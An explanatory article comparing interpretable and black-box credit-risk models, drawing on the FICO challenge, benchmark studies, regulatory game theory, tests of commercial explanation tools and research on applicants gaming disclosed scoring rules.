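Few laws forbid black-box models, but a firm that can't explain one well enough may have to use an interpretable model instead, which may be less accurate. Some of the best-known evidence on the difference in accuracy comes from a 2018 contest run by the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the main US credit score.

### The FICO challenge

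For a competition, FICO released data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the home that the owner can draw on when needed. Entrants had 23 inputs from each person's credit bureau file and had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so this group was far riskier than the borrowers most lenders see.

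FICO also wanted explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions, and for several inputs it required the estimated risk to move in only one direction as the input increased. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe the entry by Cynthia Rudin's team in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. They note that the guidelines didn't necessarily ask for an interpretable model, and they wonder whether FICO might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes a stricter contest, in which entrants were expected to build a black box and then explain it. The team's account, written at the time, is probably more reliable.

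Rudin's team built an interpretable model anyway. It starts with a points table for each input, and more points mean more risk. One input is an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, on which a higher number means lower risk. An applicant gets 1.799 points if her estimate is below 64, 1.017 if it is between 64 and 70, and so on down to −1.094 if it is above 80.

The model then groups the 23 inputs into ten "subscales", such as missed payments or length of credit history, with one to four inputs in each. It adds up the points in each subscale and converts each total into a probability of default. The final estimate is a weighted sum of the ten probabilities. A loan officer can look up each step and see which subscale raised the estimated risk most and which inputs were responsible.

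The team's longer paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), compares this model with its rivals on cases not used in training. It tests most rivals twice, once on FICO's original inputs and once on the same inputs cut into steps, as in the points tables.

| Model | Interpretable | AUC, original inputs | AUC, stepped inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
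| Two-layer additive model (the entry) | Yes | – | 0.806 |
| Single points table for all inputs | Yes | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Decision tree | If short | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | No | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | No | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | No | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The interpretable entry did at least as well as every black box. Its AUC was 0.006 higher than XGBoost's, but this difference means little because each model's AUC varied by much more than that between test samples. Preparing the inputs mattered more than choosing the model. Dividing the inputs into ranges raised the AUC of plain logistic regression by 0.03, which put it ahead of XGBoost trained on the original inputs.

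The result for XGBoost is slightly suspicious. Boosted trees choose their own thresholds, so they should gain little from inputs already cut into steps, yet XGBoost gained 0.018. The team may not have tuned it well enough for the original inputs, and a better-tuned version might have come out ahead.

First prize went to an even simpler model from IBM. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it had only two rules with three conditions each, and it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. One of the rules, given in *TED* (2018), predicts that an applicant will repay if she has at least 23 accounts in good order, an outside risk estimate of at least 70, and card balances of no more than 63% of her limits.

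FICO's judges showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Two short rules suit this test well because anybody can apply them. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that an accurate model with no real explanation might also do well on it.

The two rules also can't rank applicants within the two groups they create, a limitation that the 72% figure doesn't reflect. A lender that wanted to approve slightly fewer people would have to write new rules. When Chen and colleagues tested IBM's method themselves, its AUC was only 0.62.

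### Breiman and Rudin

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests, which he had invented, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, because he thought a model that predicts badly gives a doubtful picture of the world even if it is easy to read.

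Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that people should design interpretable models from the start. Following this advice would reduce accuracy if Breiman were right, but she denies that he is right about tables of data. In her slides for the Philadelphia Fed, she writes that most machine-learning methods are equally accurate on such data, "including sparse models", meaning models with very few parts.

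Breiman and Rudin had different simple models in mind. Breiman mainly compared a forest with a single tree, and averaging many trees is usually more accurate than using one, although not in the FICO table. Rudin compares black boxes with carefully built additive models, which can fit the data much more flexibly than a short tree can. The FICO data also favoured Rudin's position. Chen and colleagues explain that each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful on its own, and that most methods perform almost equally well on such data.

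### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman had already used the name for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

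F is the class of models considered, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error we accept. For example, F could be the seven models in the FICO table with stepped inputs, with 1 − AUC as the error and ε set at 0.01. The lowest error is 0.194, so any model with an error of up to 0.204 belongs to the set. Five of the seven do, and three of those are interpretable.

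Rudin's argument is about all possible models. Whether someone defaults on a loan depends partly on things that no credit file contains, such as an illness next year. This limits how accurate any model can be, and a great many models get close to that limit. If the set of these accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

A large set of accurate models doesn't necessarily include a simple one, because it might contain only millions of slight variations on one complicated model. Even when a simple model exists, searching for the best short rule list or scorecard can take a lot of computing. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for an interpretable model before settling for a black box, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

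A lender's choice between two models in the Rashomon set can change which applicants it refuses, even if the models have the same AUC. The lender might reject an applicant for her short credit history using one model but approve her using the other, and the explanation would be faithful in both cases. Her rejection notice would include the reason for the decision, but not the fact that the lender could have approved her using an equally accurate model.

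### How an explainable boosting machine fits its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft, is among the most widely used modern ways of fitting a generalised additive model. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of default by adding up one curve per input:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of default, β₀ is a starting value shared by everyone, and each f is a curve that depends on a single input. The older method fits smooth curves, but an EBM uses very small decision trees, so its curves can jump where the data jump.

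Suppose 10% of a bank's past borrowers defaulted. The algorithm starts by predicting 10% for everybody. It then looks at card utilisation alone and fits a tiny tree to the errors. Among the fifth of borrowers who use most of their limit, 18% defaulted, so the prediction was 8 points too low for them. Among the rest, 8% defaulted, so it was 2 points too high. The algorithm doesn't make the whole correction. It adds perhaps a hundredth of it to the utilisation curve, which moves the two predictions to 10.08% and 9.98%. (A real EBM makes these corrections in log odds, but the idea is the same.)

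Next it uses another input, such as missed payments, to fit a tiny tree to the remaining errors. After making a small correction for every input, it returns to utilisation. It repeats this cycle thousands of times, until the error on borrowers set aside from training stops falling.

The small steps matter because people who use most of their credit also tend to miss payments. If the algorithm fully fitted the curve for utilisation first, that curve would also absorb much of the effect of missed payments. Because the algorithm rotates through the inputs in tiny steps, their order hardly affects the result.

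At the end, the algorithm adds up the small trees for each input to form a single curve. It usually repeats this process on several random samples of borrowers and averages the curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that averaging small trees in this way generally improved performance. The thousands of trees are no longer needed, because the curves contain everything the model learned. This is why Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, calls an EBM's explanations exact, whereas explanations of a black box tend to be approximate.

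An additive model, which has one curve per input, can't represent interactions between inputs. In the earlier example, default risk was 5% for borrowers with neither low income nor high debt, 8% for those with low income only, 10% for those with high debt only and 25% for those with both. If an additive model gets the first three groups right, it has to predict about 15.5% for the fourth, because it can only add the two effects in log odds. A lender with a 20% cut-off would approve those borrowers by mistake.

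An EBM therefore has a second stage, which checks how much of the remaining error each pair of inputs could explain and adds a term for each of the best few. People can read a term for income and debt as a coloured grid, with income along one side and debt along the other. With this term, the model can predict 25% for the last group. The method normally stops at pairs, though, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where interactions among many inputs dominate.

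*Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* (Clark and colleagues, 2025) warns that the usual way of reading the curves can mislead because of "suppression". An input unrelated to default can still get a sloping curve if it helps to cancel noise in another input. The curve correctly shows what the model does, but a validator would be wrong to take it as a fact about borrowers. Curves are still very useful for finding faults, as doctors discovered with a model of pneumonia risk.

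### Monotonic constraints on tree models

A bank that prefers gradient-boosted trees can make them easier to defend by forcing the estimated risk to move in one direction with certain inputs, such as never falling as missed payments increase. The usual software enforces this while it builds each tree. For example, it would accept a split that lowers the risk score by 2 points for borrowers with no missed payments and raises it by 4 for everyone else. If the two changes were swapped, as they might be by chance in a small group of borrowers, the software would reject the split.

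The algorithm also has to stop later splits from reversing the order set by the first one, so it uses the midpoint between the two values, here +1, as a limit. Later splits must keep the scores of borrowers with no missed payments at or below +1 and those of the other group at or above it. Each tree's score then never falls as missed payments rise. The model's score can't fall either, because it is the sum of the trees' scores.

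With the constraint, a validator knows something about how the model behaves for every possible applicant without reading its trees. The constraint also keeps puzzling reasons, such as a credit history that is too long, off refusal notices.

The model is still a black box, since the constraint gives only the direction of an effect, not its size. The guarantee also holds only if the other inputs stay the same, which they often don't. For example, another missed payment also changes the time since the last missed payment.

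The constraint seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, when experts are right about the direction of an effect. In the FICO data, the single points table, which satisfied the constraints, had an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.801 for unconstrained logistic regression on the same stepped inputs. Nair and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for a constrained neural network on simulated card customers. Neither comparison involved constrained trees, but the result should hold for them too, because the constraint removes patterns that are mostly noise.

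### What the benchmarks show

Early comparisons across multiple datasets gave some support to each side of the dispute between Breiman and Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Random forests and combinations of different models beat logistic regression, which most lenders used, and the researchers suggested that future studies use random forests as the benchmark. They did not test modern additive models such as the EBM, which came later.

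In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested seven kinds of generalised additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 runs in all. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This means that the more accurate model isn't always the less interpretable one, though black boxes could still be somewhat better on average.

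They are better on average in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that is kept up to date. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting the rest because they were duplicates, too small, unrealistic or otherwise unsuitable. They tried up to 200 settings for each model and combined the best ones. They ranked the models with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

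LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, scored 1,532, the EBM 1,292 and linear models 919. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and the EBM should beat a linear model on about 90%. Two neural networks scored slightly higher than LightGBM. The less interpretable models therefore win on most datasets, as Breiman argued, but the largest gain comes from replacing a linear model with the EBM, which a firm can do without giving up interpretability.

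Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin. TabArena also reports how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset. On average, the best model's error was 8.3% lower than LightGBM's, 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 30.6% lower than the linear model's. If the best model for a dataset had an AUC of 0.80, these averages would correspond to roughly 0.78 for LightGBM, 0.77 for the EBM and 0.71 for the linear model. The gaps may be smaller in credit data, because percentage differences in error tend to be largest on datasets where good models make hardly any mistakes, and default is never that predictable.

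*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not test any black boxes. The EBM did consistently well at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the methods performed much more similarly, and it was hard to tell in advance which would be best. A bank should therefore try several interpretable models before deciding that a black box is justified.

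Obster found that more interpretable models tended to predict bicycle traffic in four cities less accurately. This may be because traffic depends heavily on interactions between factors such as weather and time. Rain, for example, has a different effect on a Sunday afternoon than at rush hour.

### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN have been replacing gradient-boosted trees as the most accurate models for tables. Developers pretrain these neural networks on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. A bank then gives the network a table of past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and the network predicts the new outcomes in one pass, without any training by the bank. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a post on the blog Mindful Modeler, the latest foundation models beat both boosted trees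 and tuned neural networks about 83% of the time on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and the best of the older methods, the gradient-boosted tree program CatBoost, had 0.750. TabPFN-3's advantage was larger when data were scarce. With only 750 loans, it reached 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. A bank with a new product, and so few past loans, would therefore have lost almost no accuracy by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees.

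With more data, logistic regression fell well behind newer models. On six large datasets in which 15% of borrowers defaulted, its AUC was 0.716, against 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, CatBoost dropped to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.718. Boosted trees such as CatBoost need many examples of default to learn from.

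The gap of 0.054 between logistic regression and CatBoost probably overstates how much accuracy interpretable models give up. Baesens and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression, without the stepped inputs that lenders routinely use in scorecards and that gained 0.03 on the FICO data. None of their 33 methods was a generalised additive model. In their review of earlier work, they say that new interpretable methods often give up little accuracy. The most useful missing evidence would be a direct test of an EBM against TabPFN-3 on many credit datasets.

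Foundation models are also harder to explain than boosted trees, because each prediction depends both on what the network learned in advance and on the past loans the bank supplies with each query. Baesens and colleagues ask whether an explanation would stay the same if the bank supplied different loans, and whether it reflects the bank's own borrowers or something the network learned from artificial tables.

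Some uses also require accurate default rates, not just good ranking. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank can correct this with a separate adjustment, but without one, the model would understate the capital the bank needs.

### What a gap in AUC means for a lender

To see what a difference of 0.01 in AUC means, suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 would default, and approves the 70,000 with the lowest risk scores. If it approved 70,000 at random instead, it would approve about 3,500 of the defaulters.

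If the scores of good borrowers follow a normal distribution, and the scores of defaulters follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d standard deviations, the AUC is N(d/√2), where N is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a shift of 1.09, and an AUC of 0.79 to a shift of 1.14. If the cut-off approves 70% of applicants, the first model approves 30.6% of the defaulters, or about 1,530 people, and the second approves 29.0%, or about 1,450.

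The better model therefore avoids about 80 defaults, or 5% of the total. Because the lender still approves 70,000 people, it also lends to about 80 reliable borrowers it would otherwise have refused. The same calculation gives a rough idea of the practical effect of the gaps above.

| Change of model | AUC | Defaults among approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost to the interpretable entry, FICO data | 0.800 to 0.806 | 1,370 to 1,320 |
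| CatBoost to TabPFN-3, 14 credit datasets | 0.750 to 0.764 | 1,770 to 1,660 |
| Logistic regression to CatBoost, six large credit datasets | 0.716 to 0.770 | 2,030 to 1,610 |

In TabArena's rough figures, the gap between LightGBM and the EBM is 0.01 to 0.02, which would mean about 130 more defaults with the EBM. A large lender would care about that, but it would care much more about the 420 defaults in the last row, many of which it could probably avoid with better inputs or an additive model.

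A lender also has to be sure that an accuracy gap between two models is real. If its test sample contains 500 defaulters, chance can easily move a model's AUC by 0.01. Testing both models on the same applicants helps, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Even so, a bank with few past defaults may be unable to tell whether its black box is better at all, in which case it has little reason to choose it over a model that its staff can read.

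### Whether people understand simple models better

Accepting even a small loss of accuracy makes sense only if people understand interpretable models better than black-box ones. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this assumption in 2022 in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They showed participants interpretable and black-box models for two public policy problems and asked them to predict a model's output, identify its most important inputs, and rate how well they understood it.

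People could understand a black box with explanations about as well as an interpretable model, whose structure they could see. Bell and colleagues suggest this is because models that researchers call interpretable can be hard to follow in practice, and because extra information about a model can confuse people and make them perform worse.

The first reason is consistent with the benchmarks. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels to keep them readable, but such a tree can still have 64 endpoints. According to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, people can keep only about seven rules in mind. Rudin's entry for FICO has 23 points tables that are each easy to read, but few applicants could predict their own result from all of them.

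These results weaken the case for using interpretable models to inform customers. They matter less for validators, who have weeks to study a model and can examine one curve at a time. Bell's participants also couldn't know whether the explanation of a black box was faithful, and people may find a simple but wrong explanation very easy to understand. With an EBM, validators study the same curves that produce the score.

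### Text, images and transaction histories

Interpretable models do well on FICO's data largely because the credit bureau has already condensed raw credit records into useful inputs. "Months since the last missed payment", for example, is a summary of thousands of entries, designed that way because it helps predict default. A curve for that one input can therefore capture much of the information that predicts default.

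In text, images and raw transaction records, a single input means little on its own. One pixel in a photograph of a damaged car doesn't show how much the repair will cost, and the word "late" in a loan application means different things after "never" and after "often". The meaning comes from combinations of many inputs, which a model with one curve per input and a few pairs of inputs can't represent. Deep neural networks learn these combinations from the data. Baesens and colleagues say these models have given excellent results on text, networks of connected borrowers and data that change over time, but don't measure how far interpretable models fall behind. They also mention PRAGMA, a foundation model trained on banking transactions, whose developers report gains from this training.

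Rudin disputes even this exception, stating in slides for the Philadelphia Fed that interpretable computer vision models can be as accurate as black-box networks. Such models typically compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples, so a person can see which resemblance led to the result. But a neural network still determines what counts as a resemblance, and nobody can read that network like a points table.

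With transaction histories, a bank can often narrow the accuracy gap by designing better inputs. Two customers might earn and spend the same amounts in a year, but one is overdrawn for the last week of every month and the other never is. An additive model that receives each transaction as a separate input can't detect this difference, because the difference depends on the order and timing of hundreds of payments. If an analyst adds "days overdrawn per month" as an input, the same model can use it, and the bank can cite it in a refusal notice.

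A neural network trained on the raw histories can help find such inputs, much as an insurer can use boosted trees to improve its pricing model. Any advantage the network still has after that comes from patterns that nobody has managed to describe, which the bank would also find hardest to explain to a customer it refused.

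## What explanation rules cost or save lenders and borrowers

The cost of an explanation rule depends on what the regulator demands and how lenders respond. Applicants may also change their behaviour once they learn how a lender decides.

### A regulator with only a summary to read

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models regulation as a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender wants the most accurate estimates of default. The regulator also wants, for example, smaller losses in a recession or more equal approval rates. The lender's algorithm may use hundreds of inputs, but the regulator can understand only a simplified description that gives the average effects of a few of them. The regulator decides what those average effects must be, and the lender then chooses its preferred algorithm among those that fit the description.

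In this game, the lender follows the regulator's preferences on the inputs in the description and its own on the rest. Suppose a lender considers only whether an applicant has missed payments and whether she has a credit line secured on her home. Half of all applicants have missed payments, half have a credit line, and the two are unrelated. In the lender's data, missed payments add 10 percentage points to the risk of default and a credit line subtracts 4. The regulator fears a housing slump and thinks the credit line should subtract only 3.

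Suppose also that the regulator can understand the effect of only one input, missed payments. It can ban the two-input model and dictate one that uses missed payments alone, or it can allow both inputs and dictate only the average risk for people with missed payments and for people without them.

| Applicant | Lender's preferred estimate | Regulator's preferred estimate | Result of a ban | Result of an explanation rule |
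|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, no credit line | 6% | 6% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| No missed payments, credit line | 2% | 3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Missed payments, no credit line | 16% | 16% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Missed payments, credit line | 12% | 13% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

Under the ban, every estimate is 1.5 points away from what the regulator wants, compared with 0.5 points under the explanation rule. The ban is wasteful here because the regulator and the lender nearly agree about credit lines, and the ban discards information that both value.

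A ban makes sense if they disagree strongly. If the regulator thought a credit line should add 2 points, the ban would leave each estimate 1 point away from its preference and the explanation rule would leave each 3 points away. In general, the regulator does better by allowing complex models if

min over β of E[(ℓ − r − βx)²]  <  min over β of E[(r − βx)²]

Here ℓ is the lender's preferred estimate, r is the regulator's, x is the set of inputs in the description (plus a constant), β is their effects, and E is the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the description can't capture. The right side is the error of the best simple model the regulator could dictate.

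The regulator in the second case could do better still by asking about credit lines. A standard explanation tool would report missed payments because they affect the estimates most, but nobody disputes their effect. If the explanation covers credit lines instead, the regulator can require that they add 2 points on average. The lender keeps its 10 points for missed payments, and all four estimates then match the regulator's. The paper therefore recommends an explanation targeted at the likely source of harm over one that describes average behaviour.

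Sometimes the lender and the regulator agree about every applicant's risk and differ only in which applicants they care about most. If the lender has enough data, the regulator then needs no explanation, because a flexible algorithm can fit each type of applicant separately instead of trading accuracy on one type against accuracy on another, as a simple algorithm must.

The regulator in this game is unusually powerful because it knows the data as well as the lender does and can dictate the effects of inputs, whereas US credit law only requires lenders to report their reasons. The regulator also has to know what to look for. A targeted explanation would have revealed the frozen date at Equifax only if someone had already suspected the dates.

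*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes the stage of a model's life that a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance. One advantage of explanations is that a regulator can check them before the lender makes any loans. Defaults take years to appear, and a high default rate may be due to bad luck.

### What the credit card data show

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested their theory on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 inputs to predict default within two years, and approved everyone they estimated was at least 85% likely to repay. The regulator in this test wants similar scores for minority and other applicants. Each explanation covered five inputs, and the simple models were linear regressions with only five inputs.

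The error in the table is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of repayment and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), so lower is better.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, average explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
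| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explanation removed the approval gap and raised the error by about 10%. The regulator's simple model raised the error by 22% and still left a gap of one point. The average explanation consisted mostly of inputs about missed payments and debt collection. The targeted one included the average card limit and whether the person pays off her cards in full, which are more closely related to differences between the groups. But the average explanation closed four-fifths of the gap, so targeting mattered less than having any binding constraint.

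The simple models are a weak benchmark. A linear model with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959 and an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees, so most of the accuracy the simple models lost was due to having only five inputs. The ranking stayed the same with ten and twenty inputs, but the paper did not test a well-built scorecard or an explainable boosting machine. Its results are good evidence against limiting lenders to a few inputs, but much weaker evidence against requiring interpretable models.

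In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession, in which everyone lenders had recently rejected would default. The targeted explanation cut the error in the recession from 0.178 to 0.156, close to the regulator's best possible result of 0.151. It also raised the error in good times from 0.093 to 0.125.

The paper concludes that both sides gain from complex models with explanations. In the recession test, the lender gains compared with using a simple model chosen by the regulator, but not compared with using a simple model it chooses itself. When the lender gives the recession a weight of 20%, its overall error is 0.131 with the targeted explanation, 0.142 with the regulator's choice of simple model, and 0.123 with its own.

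### Testing commercial explanation tools

The theory assumes that the description of the algorithm is correct. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested whether tools that lenders can buy describe the algorithm correctly when explaining individual refusals. FinRegLab ran the study with Stanford researchers, including Blattner and Spiess, so it is not fully independent of the theory.

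The team built four models from the credit bureau records of card applicants. Logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, and XGBoost and a larger neural network used 652. The team then took 3,000 applicants whose default risk XGBoost estimated at above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies applied their tools to these cases and named the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

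Nobody knows the true reasons for a black-box model's refusal, so the team measured fidelity indirectly. In one test, it looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant as well. In the other test, the team improved the four inputs and measured how far the estimated risk fell. It compared the results with those for four inputs chosen at random.

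| Basis for choosing the four inputs | Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | Similar applicants approved, complex models | Change in estimated risk, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk | 9% | 4% | −4 points |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | +1 point |
| Random choice | 27% | 33% | 0 points |

For the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than a random choice on the first test and no better on the second. The four SHAP tools in the table did well on both, and the inputs they identified always mattered more than closely correlated ones. So a lender can find important reasons for a black-box model's refusal if it uses the right tool.

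A lender also has to use the explanation tool correctly. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk, and did clearly worse on the complex models, probably because this ranking mixes an applicant's strong points with her weak ones. A lender that relied on such a ranking could cite a long, clean payment record as a reason for refusing her.

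Even good tools gave incomplete explanations. Improving the four inputs named by the SHAP tools in the table got only about 13% of applicants past the cut-off in the complex models. On average, any two of these tools agreed on fewer than two of the four inputs. The study also couldn't test the wording of refusal notices, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs and the companies could not translate them into reason codes.

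### Accuracy and disparities

XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 in these tests, compared with 0.820 for logistic regression. For the lender in the earlier AUC example, which approves 70,000 of 100,000 applicants, this difference would reduce defaults among approved loans from about 1,210 to 800.

The comparison favors XGBoost, which had 652 inputs while logistic regression had 44. When Blattner, Nelson and Spiess gave a linear model and boosted trees all the inputs in similar data, the gap was only 0.007, or about 55 defaults for the same lender. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) also compared models built with the same data and found that machine learning improved accuracy by up to 2%. According to FinRegLab, the most accurate model combined credit bureau records with bank account data and also had the highest approval rates for most groups at most risk thresholds.

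Lenders therefore seem to lose more accuracy by dropping inputs than by using a simpler type of model. A rule that doesn't mention inputs could still lower accuracy if lenders respond by keeping only the few inputs they find easy to explain.

The evidence on disparities is mixed. In the 2023 tests, the team set each model's cut-off so that 5% of approved applicants were expected to default. The approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants was 66% of the rate for white applicants with logistic regression, 73% with XGBoost and 81% with the large neural network. A lender that approved 60% of white applicants would therefore approve about 40% of Black and Hispanic applicants with logistic regression and 44% with XGBoost.

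XGBoost did worse by another measure, the average difference in estimated default risk between the two groups, which was 12 points with XGBoost and 10 with logistic regression. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, boosted trees also had a larger approval gap than the five-input models. Whether complexity widens or narrows the gap evidently depends on the measure, the cut-off and the inputs in the simple model. Blattner, Stark and colleagues add that none of their models had been through the fair lending review that lenders carry out before using a model.

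Some of the tools correctly identified inputs that contributed to the disparities. But dropping a few of those inputs, a traditional remedy, hardly reduced the disparities and made the models much less accurate. Other inputs still contained some of the lost information. Software that searched for models with both high accuracy and small disparities did better. A lender that wants both therefore gains more from training the model for them than from explaining it afterwards. US lenders have had less reason to do either since July 2026, when federal credit rules stopped treating unequal results alone as discrimination.

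### Applicants who learn the rule

Disclosing how a model works can also make it less accurate, because people may imitate good borrowers without becoming more likely to repay. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this effect with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders base credit decisions on how people use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use as those lenders do and paid cash rewards.

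The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, for example by making more calls in a week, to find out how hard each habit was to change. People changed their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones. They also changed simple quantities, such as the average length of their calls, more easily than complicated ones, such as how much that length varied.

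Participants then earned up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers varied how much people knew about the formula. When they disclosed it, standard machine-learning models became 23% less accurate on average. A model designed to account for manipulation became only about 8% less accurate.

Suppose an app pays 10 shillings for every extra text, and each text is slightly more trouble to send than the one before. A participant keeps sending texts until the next one isn't worth 10 shillings. If the trouble rises steadily, halving the reward halves the number of extra texts. A model that accounts for this behavior therefore gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake, even if they predicted income well before anyone had a reason to fake them. This makes it less accurate than an ordinary model while the formula is secret, but more accurate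 once people know it.

The 8% loss is an estimate for full disclosure compared with complete secrecy, and credit notices should usually cause a much smaller loss. A US notice lists about four factors without their weights. Credit files are also harder to manipulate than phone records, since a borrower can't fake five years of punctual payments. The experiment predicted traits such as income and intelligence, not repayment, so its percentages may not apply to loans. Secrecy also rarely lasts, and Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation of phone-based credit scores became common as borrowers worked out what raised their limits.

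The experiment in Kenya points to a possible drawback of interpretable models. They work best with inputs people can easily understand, and the simpler habits were also easier to fake.

### Errors and leaks that an explanation can expose

Explanations also help lenders find mistakes, which counts against these costs. One common mistake is leakage, where an input contains information from after the lending decision. Suppose a lender's records include the number of phone calls with each borrower, and its collections department made most of those calls after a missed payment. A model trained on old loans might have an AUC of 0.95, but new applicants haven't had any calls yet, so the input is useless for deciding whether to lend to them.

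Testing the model on other old loans would not expose the leak, because their records contain the same calls. A global explanation that ranked phone calls first would make most loan officers suspicious. If the lender then removed the calls from the model's inputs, the measured AUC might fall to 0.78 even as the lender's decisions improved, so the explanation would not have made the model less accurate in practice.

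Explanations can also show where a model relies on fragile data. In the credit card study, three of the five inputs in the average explanation were flags for missing entries. One flag showed that the file contained no date for a debt collection. A missing date normally means that the person has never had a debt in collection, so the model was right to associate it with lower risk. But if the bureau lost some of those dates, the model would underestimate the risk of people with unpaid debts. A validator who knows that the model relies on missing entries can check for lost dates whenever the bureau changes its records.

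### Whether refused applicants can act on the reasons

Blattner, Stark and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They then entered the changes into the models and recalculated the risk.

| Model | Applicants approved after the changes | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 8 |
| Small neural network | 66% | 7 |
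| XGBoost | 36% | 62 |
| Large neural network | 27% | 137 |

One tool proposed changes that would get 98% of applicants approved by XGBoost, but it changed an average of 235 inputs per applicant. About a quarter of the changes proposed for logistic regression and XGBoost were also larger than any the researchers saw in a year of real data.

A more accurate model may approve more people who would repay, but these figures suggest that complex models make it harder for refused applicants to find out how to qualify. The AUC does not measure this disadvantage. Part of the difference is artificial, because most of the tools treated each input as a separate change, when one action can change many inputs. Paying off a card, for example, improves an applicant's balance, her utilisation and the recent trends in both. The team thinks advice about groups of related inputs could give applicants a plausible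 path to approval.

For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes also involved none of the inputs behind the four principal reasons for refusal. This supports the argument by Barocas and colleagues that principal reasons and advice serve different purposes. A lender that wants to help refused applicants qualify should give them both.

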